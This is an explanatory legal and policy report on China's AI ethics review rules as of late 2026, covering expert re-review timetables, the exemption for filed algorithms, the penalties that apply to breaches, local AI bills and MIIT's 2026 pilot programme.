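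In Science and Technology Daily's *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026), Li Tao of Nankai University described supervision as the practical ability to understand, judge and intervene. This would be a good standard for a panel. The plant agent is not a robot, but the experts could still ask which valves it may open without confirmation, and whether operators can still predict its behaviour after it has been learning for a month.

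### A timetable for the plant agent

The table shows the ordinary procedure for the plant agent, assuming that the company is privately owned and nobody asks for more time. The dates are illustrative, and the time limits are in calendar days.

| Step | Time limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accepts the application | None | 1 March |
| Committee gives its preliminary opinion | 30 days after acceptance | 31 March |
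| Company applies for expert re-review | None | 31 March |
| Province returns the panel's opinion | 30 days after receiving the application | 30 April |
| Committee makes its decision | No separate limit | 5 May |
| Company registers the approved project | 30 days after approval | 4 June |
| Committee carries out its first follow-up review | Normally within six months | 5 November |

The two reviews take 60 days if each uses its full time, and the company in this example waits 65 days for a decision. The company should plan for a longer wait, because the committee can extend its deadline and the company needs time to prepare the file for the panel.

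The experts have less than 30 days to review a project, because the period starts when the province receives the application. The province must first find the experts, check them for conflicts of interest and send them the file. The 2023 Review Measures required an answer "generally" within 30 days. The Chinese text of the 2026 measures omits that word, which makes the limit firmer, but the measures provide no remedy if the province is late. If the province doesn't answer, the company can't treat the project as approved, because it still hasn't passed re-review.

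The committee or service centre carries out the six-monthly follow-up reviews without the expert panel. The panel is involved again only if the ethical risks change significantly. Article 25 of the 2026 measures then requires a new first review and a new expert re-review.

Frequent updates are as much of a problem here as they were for the ward robot. If the company updates the plant agent every four weeks, it can't treat each update as a significant change, because the next one would arrive before the experts had finished reviewing the last. But if it calls every update minor, the outside experts won't have a chance to disagree.

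The robot guideline offers a partial solution. According to Science and Technology Daily, it says developers should reassess the risks after a major technical update, an expansion of functions, an increase in autonomy or a change of use, and repeat the review if necessary. The plant agent's committee could adopt the same triggers. A faster temperature forecast might need only a note in the file. If the agent were allowed to override a safety alarm, the project should probably go back to the panel, because the agent's autonomy would increase.

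### What happens in an emergency

In a public emergency, the usual 60-day limit falls to 72 hours, and the committee or service centre has 36 of them. Article 27 of the 2026 measures sets no separate deadline for the experts, but their time counts towards the 72 hours under the 2023 Review Measures. That should leave the other 36 hours for the experts and everyone else involved in the second stage.

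Suppose a flood cuts off several villages, and a company wants to adapt its inspection drones to choose landing sites and deliver medicine without a pilot. If the committee accepts the application at 8 a.m. on Monday, it should finish its initial review by 8 p.m. on Tuesday, and the whole process should end by 8 a.m. on Thursday. The last 36 hours have to cover the application to the province, the choice of experts, their vote and the committee's final decision. Under the measures, these limits apply only "generally", so a short overrun wouldn't automatically be a breach.

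The voting rule stays the same in an emergency, so the province still needs at least four experts to agree. It would struggle to find them in time without an existing list of experts willing to work at night. The 2023 Review Measures require provinces and ministries to set up a mechanism for expert re-review, and such a list would be a sensible part of it. The committee also needs members or invited advisers who understand the technology.

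In thirty-six hours, the drone company could show that a pilot can take over during a descent and that the drone lands safely when it loses its signal, but not how the system behaves over several weeks. The committee could therefore limit its approval to the flooded area and a period of two weeks, and write those limits into its opinion before sending it to the panel. The measures call for closer follow-up of emergency projects, so reviews every six months would not be enough for a two-week operation.

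### The exemption for projects already under regulation

Some listed projects can skip the panel. Article 34 of the 2023 Review Measures allowed this where the state already controlled an activity through administrative approval or similar measures, and compliance with ethical requirements was part of that control. Article 26 of the 2026 measures adapts the exemption to AI in three ways:

- It names the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services as examples.
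- It adds registration and filing to administrative approval.
- It omits a sentence requiring regulators and the organisations doing the work to strictly fulfil their responsibilities for ethics.

The addition of filing matters most because a regulator that approves a project takes responsibility for allowing it, whereas a filing may involve only a check of the company's documents. The 2023 wording arguably already covered filings through its reference to similar measures, but a company had to make that argument. The omitted sentence may still apply through the 2023 text. CSET's translation of the August 2025 draft has the exemption in almost the same words, so the public consultation did little to change it.

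A filing alone doesn't qualify an activity for the exemption, because the regulator must also take ethics into account. CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) leaves out this condition and describes the exemption as covering any activity that already has regulatory approval in a relevant area. A company that relied on this summary could skip a required review.

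The second condition is also ambiguous. It requires ethical compliance to be 审批条件、监管内容 ("approval conditions, supervision content"), and the comma between the two terms can mean "and" or "or". CSET's translation of the draft uses "and", which would require ethics to be both a condition of approval and part of the regulator's supervision. Geopolitechs' translation of the final text uses "or", under which a company could claim the exemption because a set of rules mentions ethics somewhere, even if the regulator never considers ethics when it accepts the filing. The stricter reading better fits the purpose of avoiding duplicate reviews, since a regulator that hasn't considered ethics has done no ethics review to duplicate.

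Article 26 doesn't identify who decides whether a project is exempt. A company may decide for itself, so its committee should ask the province for written confirmation. An exempt project still needs a first review. It also remains on the re-review list, so the six-monthly follow-up and the duty to register it should still apply.

### Which entries on the list the exemption empties

The exemption probably removes most systems under the list's public opinion entry from expert re-review. According to 解 and colleagues, providers of recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis services must file their algorithms if these have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The list uses almost the same test, so a service that meets one will usually meet the other. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that generative AI products need two filings, one with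 the central internet regulator for the algorithm and one with its provincial office for the service. The panel would mainly be left with systems that are not offered to the public, such as a research model that a university keeps in its laboratory.

Some projects under the human-machine fusion entry could be exempt from re-review. 段 and colleagues think companion robots may fall under this entry because they affect people's emotions. They add that a company offering a companion service could skip re-review if it has completed the safety assessment and algorithm filing under separate rules on human-like AI, and if meeting ethics requirements is a condition of that filing. Those rules, in force since 15 July 2026, require an assessment when a provider launches such a service, changes its technology significantly, or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Article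 26 doesn't list these rules, so the argument depends on the words "and so on" (等) after its list. An artificial limb that responds to nerve signals is unlikely to qualify for the exemption through any of these filings.

Most highly autonomous decision systems should stay within re-review. A plant agent, a surgical robot or a robotaxi doesn't recommend videos or generate media for the public, so the three sets of internet rules mostly don't apply. There are, however, some ways in which such a system might escape:

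| Possible route | Example | How strong is the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation rules cover algorithms that make dispatch decisions | A system that assigns delivery riders and sets their deadlines | Plausible, if the company must file the algorithm and the filing covers ethics |
| The system contains a generative AI model that the company has filed | A plant agent that uses a chatbot to explain its actions | Weak, because the filing concerns the chatbot and not the valves |
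| Another regulator approves the product | A surgical robot or robotaxi | Depends on whether ethics is a condition of that approval |

The delivery system is the hardest case because it may be autonomous enough and dangerous enough on the road to belong on the list, but it is also the kind of system the recommendation rules address. Geopolitechs reports that audits of ride-hailing and delivery algorithms now require a human override, which would test whether people can actually control the system. It doesn't identify the rule behind this requirement, so a committee should ask to see it before accepting the exemption.

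The argument for the exemption is that two government reviews of the same system waste time. In its official explanation, MIIT presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. It could also improve the remaining reviews, because chatbots and recommendation systems are numerous, and assigning five experts to each would leave fewer for driverless cars and chemical plants. The internet regulator probably also knows more about how information spreads online than a panel that meets once.

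However, the regulator's checks may not cover human control. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* notes that China's earlier regulations, including those on generative AI, concentrated on content safety, algorithms and data protection, and gave little guidance on ethics or autonomous agents. A chatbot could pass a filing because it refuses to produce illegal content, even if its operators have no reliable way to stop it from encouraging a vulnerable user. The recommendation rules require a button that turns off personalised recommendations, which gives each user some control but doesn't help staff who need to stop the whole system from spreading a false flood warning.

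Geopolitechs also reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. This makes it easier to argue that filing takes ethics into account. But if the proof is only the approval of the company's own committee, the regulator can tell that a first review took place but not whether it was done well, which the expert panel is meant to check.

Timing is another problem, because expert re-review comes before development, while the filing duties fall on companies that provide a service. A team could build and test a listed system for a year, expecting to file it at launch, without any outside expert looking at the plan. 段 and colleagues give the example of a company that has already filed. The safer reading follows that example, so a new project would have to go to the panel unless an existing filing already covered the work.

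The argument against exemption from re-review is stronger for systems that can injure someone than for ordinary recommendation services. A committee can settle many cases by comparing the filing with the controllability criterion. An expert panel would add little if the regulator has already examined everything in that criterion. If the filing doesn't address the criterion at all, the company should apply for re-review even if it could defend a claim to be exempt.

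## What legal force the commitments have

A company that wrongly skips expert re-review has broken the rules, but the review measures contain no fine or other penalty of their own. The human control clause has none either. What happens to someone who ignores these documents therefore depends on other Chinese laws. Five questions help to establish how much force a document has:

1. Who issued it, and can that body make binding rules?
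2. What is its rank?
3. Does it use words of duty, such as 应 ("shall" or "should"), or does it only encourage?
4. Which penalty applies to a breach?
5. Who may impose that penalty?

A document's legal rank determines whether it can create penalties. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) (the Administrative Penalty Law) reserves that power for laws, administrative regulations and government rules, and Article 16 expressly excludes normative documents. The penalties it lists range from warnings and public criticism to fines, confiscation, loss of licences and detention. A ministry therefore needs a text that ranks above a normative document to create even a warning.

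| Document | Issuer | Rank | Words of duty | Penalty | Who may impose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 Ethical Norms | Expert committee | None | Yes | None | Nobody |
| Chongqing's review guide | City science bureau | Local normative document | Yes, but as "general guidance" | Only in other laws | Agencies those laws empower |
| 2023 Review Measures | Ten bodies, led by MOST | Normative document | Yes | Only in other laws | "The agency with jurisdiction" |
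| 2026 AI Review Measures | Ten bodies, led by MIIT | Normative document | Yes | Only in other laws, four of them named | Agencies those laws empower |
| Progress Law | Legislature | Law | Yes | Orders to correct, warnings, loss of funds, bans | The competent department |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Legislature | Law | For the state only | None | Nobody |

### The 2021 Ethical Norms on their own

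The 2021 Ethical Norms use mandatory language throughout, and Article 3 sets six basic requirements for all AI activities, including human control. But the expert committee that issued them cannot make law or punish anyone. If a hospital refuses a patient's request to stop its triage system, the patient cannot ask a regulator to fine the hospital under the human control clause.

The clause could still matter in a legal dispute. If a hospital wrote it into its contract with the vendor, a court could enforce it as a contract term. An official could also use it to interpret Article 107 of the Progress Law, which prohibits research, development and commercialisation that "compromise" scientific ethics but doesn't define scientific ethics. But the company would have a good reply, because the list of AI ethics principles that the ministries wrote in 2026 doesn't include a right to stop a system.

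### How local rules and funders give ethics norms more force

Chongqing's review guide, an official document that a government bureau tells organisations to follow, lists the 2021 norms among its sources. But the guide leaves out the rights to refuse, withdraw and stop. Every page labels it a normative document, so it can't create penalties. Its chapter on breaches, headed "reminder of the risks of violations", repeats the list in the 2023 Review Measures and refers readers to other laws.

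Funders have more power, because they can refuse money without proving that anyone broke a law. Beijing Review reported that the 2022 Opinions ban funding for scientific activities that breach ethics codes. The National Natural Science Foundation's misconduct rules, revised in December 2022, count a breach of research ethics norms as misconduct at every stage of a funded project, from the application to the use of the results.

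The Shenzhen city government's November 2024 plan for ethics governance is stricter. For city-funded projects in AI and other key fields, the project leader and the organisation must sign an ethics pledge before the project is approved. Under a "one-vote veto" (一票否决), a single past breach of ethics requirements is enough to reject an applicant for city research projects, science awards and honorary titles. The plan also calls for on-site inspections and lists possible consequences for a breach, including an order to stop the work, recovery of funds, loss of awards and a temporary ban from publicly funded research.

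These funding rules refer to ethics in general and don't mention the 2021 norms or a right to stop a system. A funder could add a specific requirement to its grant agreement, for example that ordinary users must be able to suspend the system during trials. The researcher would then owe the funder a duty that the human control clause alone doesn't create.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

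China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendment added an AI clause that is less demanding than it sounds in Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), which describes the change as embedding AI governance in a fundamental national security law.

Under Article 20 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the state supports AI research and the building of computing infrastructure, "improves AI ethical norms", and strengthens risk monitoring and security supervision. The article places no duty on companies, so a company can't violate it. It doesn't mention human control, ethics committees or the 2021 norms. *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, likewise concludes that the amendment did not change network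 operators' obligations.

The same amendment steeply raised some fines, but these apply to breaches of cybersecurity duties. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the maximum rose from RMB 1 million to RMB 10 million (about US$1.43 million) for operators of critical infrastructure, and from RMB 100,000 to RMB 2 million for other network operators. A network operator with no emergency plan for cyberattacks, for example, can be fined RMB 10,000 to 50,000, but the law has no equivalent fine for a developer with no plan for an AI system that stops obeying its users.

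Scholars disagree about the amendment's value. 赵鹏, a law professor quoted by Huanqiu, says it supports innovation while protecting the legal interests that AI affects. 洪敬富 (2026), a political scientist at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, objects that Article 20 mentions ethics but gives individuals no rights to privacy, information or a remedy. The text supports him on that point. His larger claim, that the amendment is an important step in upgrading China's digital authoritarianism, needs more evidence than an article this general can provide.

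Still, Article 20 gives officials a basis in national law for writing further AI ethics norms. It directs the state to improve such norms, so the ministries can cite it if they later issue binding rules on human control.

### Which acts are breaches, and who investigates them

The review measures are more precise about wrongdoing. Article 47 of the 2023 Review Measures, in CSET's translation, lists six kinds of breach by an organisation or its researchers:

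- obtaining approval through fraud, or forging or altering review documents
- carrying out a project on the re-review list without passing both reviews
- carrying out any other project without the required approval
- going beyond what the review approved
- interfering with or obstructing a review
- violating the measures in any other way

Article 48 has a shorter list of breaches for committees and their members. In both cases, "the agency with jurisdiction" must punish the breach or otherwise deal with it under laws, administrative regulations and relevant provisions. Anyone who causes damage may also have to pay compensation, and criminal law applies if the conduct is a crime. The 2026 AI Review Measures contain no such lists, so the 2023 lists also cover AI projects.

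Most of the items concern the review procedure, and none is about building a system that people can't control. The final item is broad enough to cover a team that fails to report a new risk, but it applies only when someone violates a duty in the measures.

Under Article 49, the organisation must investigate breaches promptly and on its own initiative. If the organisation or its head is under suspicion, the government department above it investigates instead. A private company usually has no such department, so the provincial science and technology department organises the investigation. This will normally happen when a company skips expert re-review, because the company is responsible for applying for that review and would itself be under suspicion.

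Article 50 requires provinces and ministries to supervise these investigations and to handle major cases. Article 51 assigns cases involving government-funded projects to the department or body that manages the project. For AI, this division may not match the 2026 measures, which let each province choose the department that supervises AI ethics. Shenzhen assigns AI research to its science bureau and the AI industry to its industry bureau. Because a company may fall under both, someone reporting a breach there would be wise to write to both bureaus.

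In ethics cases, departments may follow the procedure in MOST's rule on investigating violations in science and technology activities. The revised rule took effect on 20 March 2026. Investigators can inspect laboratories, interview witnesses and commission repeat experiments or tests. In an AI case, they could presumably commission a stop test. They have six months to finish, plus up to six more in especially large or complex cases. A developer that updates its AI agent every four weeks would release about six versions in six months.

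Departments can act sooner in some cases. If there is evidence that a violation has already had severe effects, the rule requires them to suspend the work or ask a body with that power to do so. Investigators must also immediately report or refer a violation that may affect public health and safety.

### Why the review measures borrow their penalties

Both sets of measures have the usual form of a normative document (规范性文件). The source address in CSET's translation of the 2023 text shows that MOST's website files it under "gfxwj", the pinyin initials of that term. MOST's rule on violations, by contrast, is a departmental rule, which the ministry issued as Order No. 24.

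*AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in Xinhua's weekly magazine Liaowang, calls the 2026 measures a departmental rule. Whether this is correct has little effect on the current text, which creates no penalties either way. It could matter if the measures are revised, since a departmental rule can introduce warnings, public criticism and limited fines for conduct that no law or administrative regulation covers. But the Progress Law already sets penalties for violations of scientific ethics, and where a law sets penalties, a departmental rule must stay within their types and range. A substantial new fine would probably need a law or an administrative regulation.

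The ban on creating penalties doesn't make the measures optional. The Progress Law's article on ethics review refers to "relevant regulations of the state". The measures supply the details of those regulations, so an organisation that ignores the measures also risks violating a national law.

Article 32 of the 2026 measures lists four laws under which breaches can be punished: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Progress Law. It also refers to "other" laws, regulations and provisions, but it doesn't specify which penalty applies to which breach. To punish a breach, an official has to find an article in one of those laws that covers the conduct.

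The Progress Law is the obvious place to start, and two of its articles are relevant:

| | Article 112 | Article 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Research, development or commercialisation that compromises scientific ethics, or endangers national security, public interests or human health | Scientific activity that breaches the relevant management rules |
| First response | Order to correct | Order to correct within a time limit, with a possible warning or public reprimand |
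| If the project has state funds | End the activity and recover the money | The department may suspend, recover or end the funding |
| If there are illegal gains | End the activity and confiscate the gains | No provision |
| If the case is serious | Publicity, penalties under other laws, and a temporary ban from state-funded work and from applying for related permits | A temporary ban from carrying out or managing state-funded work |

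Both articles also provide for sanctions against the people directly responsible. Neither sets a fine for breaching ethics, though Article 112 provides for one for falsifying research results or trading in academic papers. The law doesn't define "serious" or specify how long a ban lasts. MOST's rule on violations has a scale of bans for organisations, from two years or less to permanent, but Article 47 of that rule applies only its procedure to ethics violations and leaves the penalties to the law. A department could use the scale as a guide, but the rule doesn't require it to.

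The other three laws can be used to punish an ethics breach only when it also breaks another rule. Article 28 of the Data Security Law requires data processing and new data technology to conform to social morality and ethics, but the law's fines for failing to protect data are for violations of other articles. The Cybersecurity Law punishes network security failures.

The Personal Information Protection Law comes closest to the human control clause. Under Article 24, people can refuse a decision that has a major effect on them if an organisation makes it solely by automated means, and they can ask for an explanation. Serious violations can lead to a fine of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover. A bank customer denied a loan by software therefore has a stronger claim under this law than under the 2021 norms. But the right covers only decisions that use personal information,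 so it doesn't help a worker who wants to stop a machine.

### A company that skips the expert panel

Suppose the company developing the chemical plant agent decides that the agent's tight limits keep it off the re-review list. Its own committee approves the project, and the team works for eight months without applying to the province. An employee then reports the company.

The provincial department would first have to show that the agent belongs on the list, which could be difficult because the measures don't define "highly autonomous decision system". The Administrative Penalty Law requires penalties to be based on facts and proportionate to the harm. The company can defend itself, ask for administrative reconsideration and then sue. If its committee wrote down sensible reasons for its classification, the company has a fair chance of avoiding a penalty, though the department could still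 tell it to apply for re-review.

If the agent clearly belongs on the list, the company has committed the second breach in Article 47. Article 113 of the Progress Law fits this breach best, because skipping a required review breaks the rules for managing scientific work even if the agent is harmless. The department would order the company to correct the breach, presumably by pausing the project and applying for re-review, and might add a warning or public reprimand.

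Article 112 is harder to apply. The department would have to argue that developing the agent without the second review itself compromises scientific ethics, or that the agent endangers human health. If it succeeded and the company had already sold the agent, the department could confiscate the proceeds as illegal gains. In a serious case, it could also bar the company from applying for related permits. That would hurt a robotaxi developer, which needs permits to operate, much more than a company whose software needs none.

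The company has more to lose by skipping the review panel if it has state funding. With a public grant of RMB 5 million, it could lose both the grant and the project. If it has no grant, skipping the panel saves it up to 30 days, and for a first breach it mainly risks an order to comply. A ban from state-funded research is little deterrent to a company that has never applied for such funding.

Forging the panel's approval would be much more serious. Rules that MOST and 21 other bodies issued in August 2022 treat obtaining ethics approval through fraud as research misconduct. The people responsible could then face consequences in their careers and under the Progress Law, as well as criminal liability if the forgery amounts to a crime.

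### An approved robot that nurses cannot stop

In the second case, an ethics committee has approved the robot that moves patients. During a trial on the ward, nurses find that pressing "stop" on the tablet does nothing until the robot has finished its lift. The controllability criterion should prevent this. Article 15(3) of the 2026 measures sets out what reviewers examine, but it doesn't directly require the developer to build a system that users can stop. The sanction depends on how the fault arose and what the company did about it.

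| What happened | Likely breach | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| The company knew the control didn't work and told the committee that it did | Obtaining approval through fraud | Sanctions under the Progress Law, and a misconduct case |
| The company removed a working control after approval | Going beyond the approval, and failing to report a changed risk | Order to correct, with a possible warning |
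| The company and the committee honestly believed the control worked | Probably none | The committee can suspend or end the project |
| The committee never asked whether nurses could stop the robot | Possibly neglect of duty by its members | Penalties or discipline for the members |
| The company discovered a software flaw and left it in place | Possibly failing to fix a security defect under the Cybersecurity Law | Order to correct and a warning, then a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000 if the company refuses |
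| The robot puts patients in danger | Endangering human health under the Progress Law | Order to correct, and confiscation of any illegal gains |

The Cybersecurity Law is the only one in the table with a definite fine, but it may not apply here. Article 24 covers "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in network products, and a robot that receives commands over the hospital's network could count as a network product. The company would argue that the law is about attacks and data leaks, and that a badly designed stop button is neither. The argument for a fine would be much stronger if hackers could block the button.

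Danger to patients is a sounder basis for action, because Article 112 of the Progress Law covers it even if the company followed every step of the ethics review. Anyone the robot injures can also claim compensation. Product safety and medical device rules may allow stronger sanctions, but those sanctions would be for the danger rather than the loss of human control, and would apply to an unsafe mechanical hoist too.

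The hardest case is an honest mistake that has not yet hurt anyone. The nurses can't stop the robot, but nobody has lied, exceeded the approval or ignored a known defect. The committee can suspend the project, and the company must report the new risk. If the company promptly reports the risk and complies with any suspension, there is probably nothing to punish, which seems fair. If it keeps using the robot after a suspension, it is operating without a valid approval, a breach that officials can deal with much more easily.

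### National and local AI legislation in late 2026

A dedicated AI law could close some of these gaps. China still had no comprehensive national AI law in mid-October 2026, although Liaowang reported that work on one was speeding up. People the magazine interviewed wanted a national law to establish that AI has no legal personality and that humans bear responsibility for it, and to divide that responsibility among those who provide, deploy and use AI. The 2021 norms make humans "ultimately" responsible but do not specify how that responsibility is divided.

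Local legislatures are moving faster. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022. According to Liaowang, the bills of 2026 had reached these stages by October:

- **Guangzhou:** a revised draft was about to go to its third reading.
- **Jiangsu, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen:** the drafts had entered their first reading.
- **Hangzhou and Guangdong:** public consultations had taken place between July and September, and first readings were due soon.

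These bills all promote the AI industry or its development, but they also bring together existing requirements, including ethics review, safety assessment and algorithm filing. Liaowang connects several provisions to keeping AI "always under human control", the phrase from the 2021 norms. Jiangsu's draft covers algorithmic decisions in areas such as government, health care, finance and the courts. If a decision may affect people's rights or the public interest, the provider would have to explain it in understandable terms to those entitled to ask. Hangzhou's draft would require algorithm providers to assess fairness and explainability and to tell users the basic principles and limits of their algorithms. It would also require records of how AI helps officials make public decisions.

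These provisions would help people understand and challenge a decision, which is part of controlling a system. But an explanation doesn't let a nurse stop a robot, and Liaowang mentions no right to suspend or switch off an AI system in any of the drafts.

The bills could have more force than the review measures because local people's congresses pass them. Under Article 12 of the Administrative Penalty Law, local regulations of this kind can create any penalty except those that restrict personal freedom or revoke a business licence. A city could therefore try to introduce a fine for skipping an ethics review. But if a national law already provides penalties for a violation, local regulations, like departmental rules, must stay within the range of those penalties. The city would have to argue that the Progress Law sets no specific penalty for failing to carry out a review. Shenzhen's 2024 plan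 already calls for writing ethics supervision and the handling of breaches into local legislation.

### Little bite, or pressure by other means

On one reading, these commitments are soft law with little practical force. Nobody can enforce the human control clause directly. The review measures impose real duties, but a privately funded company that breaks them faces no fixed fine, and the new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law binds only the state. The re-review list is also unclear, which gives a company a plausible excuse for treating its system as not covered.

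The other reading is that the commitments have force in practice because Chinese organisations need so much from the government. Universities depend on public grants, and an applicant in Shenzhen can lose a grant over a single ethics breach. A serious breach of the rules for scientific work can also put an organisation in a national database of research dishonesty, which under MOST's rule shares its data with the national credit information platform. Companies that offer chatbots or recommendation services must register their algorithms, and Zhong Lun reported in 2023 that a working ethics committee had become a vital criterion for registration. A three-month delay in launching a chatbot could cost a company far more than a fine of RMB 500,000.

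The second reading better describes universities, state institutes and large internet companies. For them, the lack of a fine in the measures is no reason to ignore the rules. But officials can easily check that a committee exists or that someone signed a pledge, whereas they would have to visit a ward to learn whether a nurse can stop a robot. The pressure therefore encourages organisations to set up committees and complete paperwork more than to build good controls.

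The pressure to comply is also weakest for some of the systems where human control matters most. Public chatbots need an algorithm filing and may be exempt from expert re-review because of it. The developer of a privately funded agent that runs a chemical plant must go through expert re-review, but may need no research grant or algorithm filing, so the government has much less to withhold if the developer doesn't comply.

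## How the rules have been carried out so far

The 2023 Review Measures have been in force for three years and the 2026 AI Review Measures for about eight months. In that time the government has opened a national registration platform and run a six-month pilot programme, and some organisations have set up committees or built software for reviewers. Much more public information is available about these preparations than about individual reviews.

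Five signs would help to show whether organisations and officials are applying the rules:

| Sign | What it would show | What is known in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committees on the national platform | Organisations have someone to review their projects | The platform exists, but web searches turned up no total |
| Annual reports | Committees are meeting and reviewing projects | Three yearly deadlines have passed |
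| Expert re-reviews | Provinces can convene a panel and reach an opinion | Several provinces had begun preparing by 2024, but searches turned up no completed case |
| Refused or halted projects | Committees are willing to say no | The measures don't require organisations to publish them |
| Penalties | Breaches have consequences | Summaries of the pilot programme don't mention any |

### Registered committees and annual reports

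The registration platform was ready when the 2023 measures took effect. Its user manual, *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台用户操作手册* by the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (2023), is dated November 2023, a month earlier. The manual describes how to register ethics committees and activities that need expert re-review. Government departments have their own accounts, so officials can presumably count both, but three web searches found no published count.

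China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China* summarises the 2023 draft, under which an organisation would register its committee's members, charter and working rules and keep them up to date. Registration is little evidence of how well a committee works, because an organisation could supply all of this even if its committee had never met.

A total would also be hard to interpret without knowing how many organisations need a committee. As of June 2025, China had 1,365 universities offering undergraduate degrees, 38,355 hospitals, about 504,000 high-tech companies, and 2.118 million legal entities in scientific research and technical services (夏婷, 王黎琦 and 葛海涛, *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, 2026). If 10,000 high-tech companies had registered committees, that would be about 2% of them. But many of the others may do no ethically sensitive research, and Article 4 of the 2023 Review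 Measures lets companies that do none choose whether to set up a committee. Since no document defines "sensitive", nobody outside government can work out what share of the organisations required to have a committee have complied.

Organisations should by now have submitted annual reports in March 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2026 AI Review Measures came out around the time of the last deadline, so the first reports on a year of reviews under them are due by 31 March 2027. The public may not see much of these reports. Article 3 of the 2023 measures requires openness about the review system and its procedures, but it doesn't mention results. A patient could cite it to ask how a hospital's committee works, but it would be less help in finding out which projects the committee had refused.

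### Refusals, suspensions and penalties

The lack of publicity about refusals or penalties does not show that there have been none. A company whose committee rejects a project has little reason to announce it. Penalties may also be hard to recognise, because officials have to impose them under other laws. If a province reprimanded a robot company under the Progress Law, someone searching for penalties under the AI measures could easily miss the case.

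Counts of refusals and penalties would need context even if officials published them. A committee that refuses nothing may be approving every plan as submitted, or it may be sending weak plans back until the team fixes them. It would be more useful to know how many plans changed because of a review, and what changed. Similarly, a year without penalties is hard to interpret without knowing how many laboratories inspectors visited.

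### The pilot programme of June to November 2026

MIIT's general office announced the AI ethics review pilot on 9 May 2026. It ran from 1 June to 30 November in provincial-level regions that have a national pilot zone for AI innovation and application. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), each provincial authority was to nominate one or two cities and submit a plan by 20 May, 11 days after the notice.

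MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes the pilot as requiring companies and research institutions to conduct ethics reviews. The national measures already required this throughout mainland China. The pilot was meant to work out how to carry out the reviews, so it gave companies outside the chosen cities no reason to wait.

SESEC groups the work into four areas:

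- **Local rules:** provinces refine their review rules, and cities coordinate the departments involved.
- **Review bodies:** organisations set up ethics committees, and cities build service centres for those without one.
- **Practice:** cities carry out reviews, provinces organise expert re-reviews, and both turn what works into standards.
- **Risk information:** national, provincial and city authorities share information, report risks and issue early warnings.

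The notice directed the participating cities to existing guidelines on AI ethics risk assessment and on the ethics of generative AI. Each province had to set up a procedure for expert re-review and carry out at least three re-reviews during the pilot. MIIT planned to use the experience to update the re-review list, and the update could provide the first official example of a "highly autonomous" system.

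The programme was also to produce a database of ethics risk cases and more than five standards, on subjects such as risk assessment and how to set up a committee. Xinhua adds that the notice called for a national risk monitoring service, training materials and regular ethics courses. These measures would address several problems that make reviews difficult, such as committees having few worked examples and no common threshold for human control.

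MIIT was to check progress every month, keep track of the reviews and help with practical problems. At the end, the cities submit summary reports for evaluation. Regions that do well can receive official recognition, publicity at major events, and preferential policies and funding. These rewards encourage cities to take part, but also to choose projects that will make them look successful. A city might gain more from ten quick reviews of harmless software than from one difficult review that ends in a refusal. Whether it does depends largely on how MIIT scores the reports, which SESEC's summary doesn't describe.

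On 26 August, vice-minister Xin Guobin confirmed that the pilot had begun, saying MIIT was organising AI ethics review and services in "multiple cities" (多个城市), according to 成都商报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026). Neither that report nor The Beijing News names the cities or gives the number of reviews. Xin also said China had produced nearly 200 key AI standards, but that figure covers AI in general and isn't a result of the pilot.

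Two news searches and one web search turned up no list of the pilot cities, no results and no completed re-review. The lack of results means little so far, because the pilot ended only days ago and MIIT still has to evaluate the reports. The missing list is a little more surprising, since nominations were due in May. Without it, a company can't easily find out whether its city took part and may have a working service centre.

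### What a quota of three re-reviews can show

Three re-reviews are enough to test whether a province can run the procedure at all, since officials have to find suitable experts and get their opinion on time. If the experts can't agree on what "highly autonomous" means, even one case will reveal the problem.

Some of this preparation began well before the pilot. 周维佳 and colleagues reported in 2024 that Sichuan's science department had asked government departments and research institutions to nominate experts for a provincial pool. Candidates needed a senior professional title or a doctorate, and the department preferred people with experience or training in ethics review. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu had also started assembling experts and working on re-review. The article doesn't describe a completed case in any of them.

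Three cases are far too few to show how strict the panels are. Suppose expert panels would reject 30% of all listed projects. If a province picked three projects at random, all three would pass about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). If ten provinces each did this, the chance of all 30 projects passing would fall to about 1 in 44,000, so the combined results would be much more informative. But the provinces probably didn't pick at random, and a company that volunteers for a re-review is likely to be better prepared than one that hopes to avoid it.

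The quota also doesn't measure how many listed projects went ahead without the panel re-review they needed. 周维佳 and colleagues consider finding those projects one of the main difficulties. They argue that relying only on reports from project leaders and their organisations is unrealistic, because leaders may avoid review and organisations may report late or not at all.

The quota, as SESEC describes it, also did not require the cases to come from particular entries on the list. A province could meet it with three projects on brain implants or public opinion algorithms, without ever considering whether people can stop an autonomous machine. The published results will be much more useful if they include the type of system, the experts' main questions and any changes the team made.

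The pilot was also too short to show whether teams kept to their plans after approval. Even a project approved on the first day wouldn't have been due for its first six-monthly review until after the pilot ended.

Inconsistency between provinces would be easier to study. 周维佳 and colleagues expected panels without mature experience to apply different standards, letting some risky projects go ahead and blocking some acceptable ones. MIIT could test this with few resources by giving the same anonymised project file to panels in two provinces. If one panel approved a plant agent and the other rejected it, their reasons would show which terms in the list or the criteria need a clearer definition.

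### A company committee at Soul App

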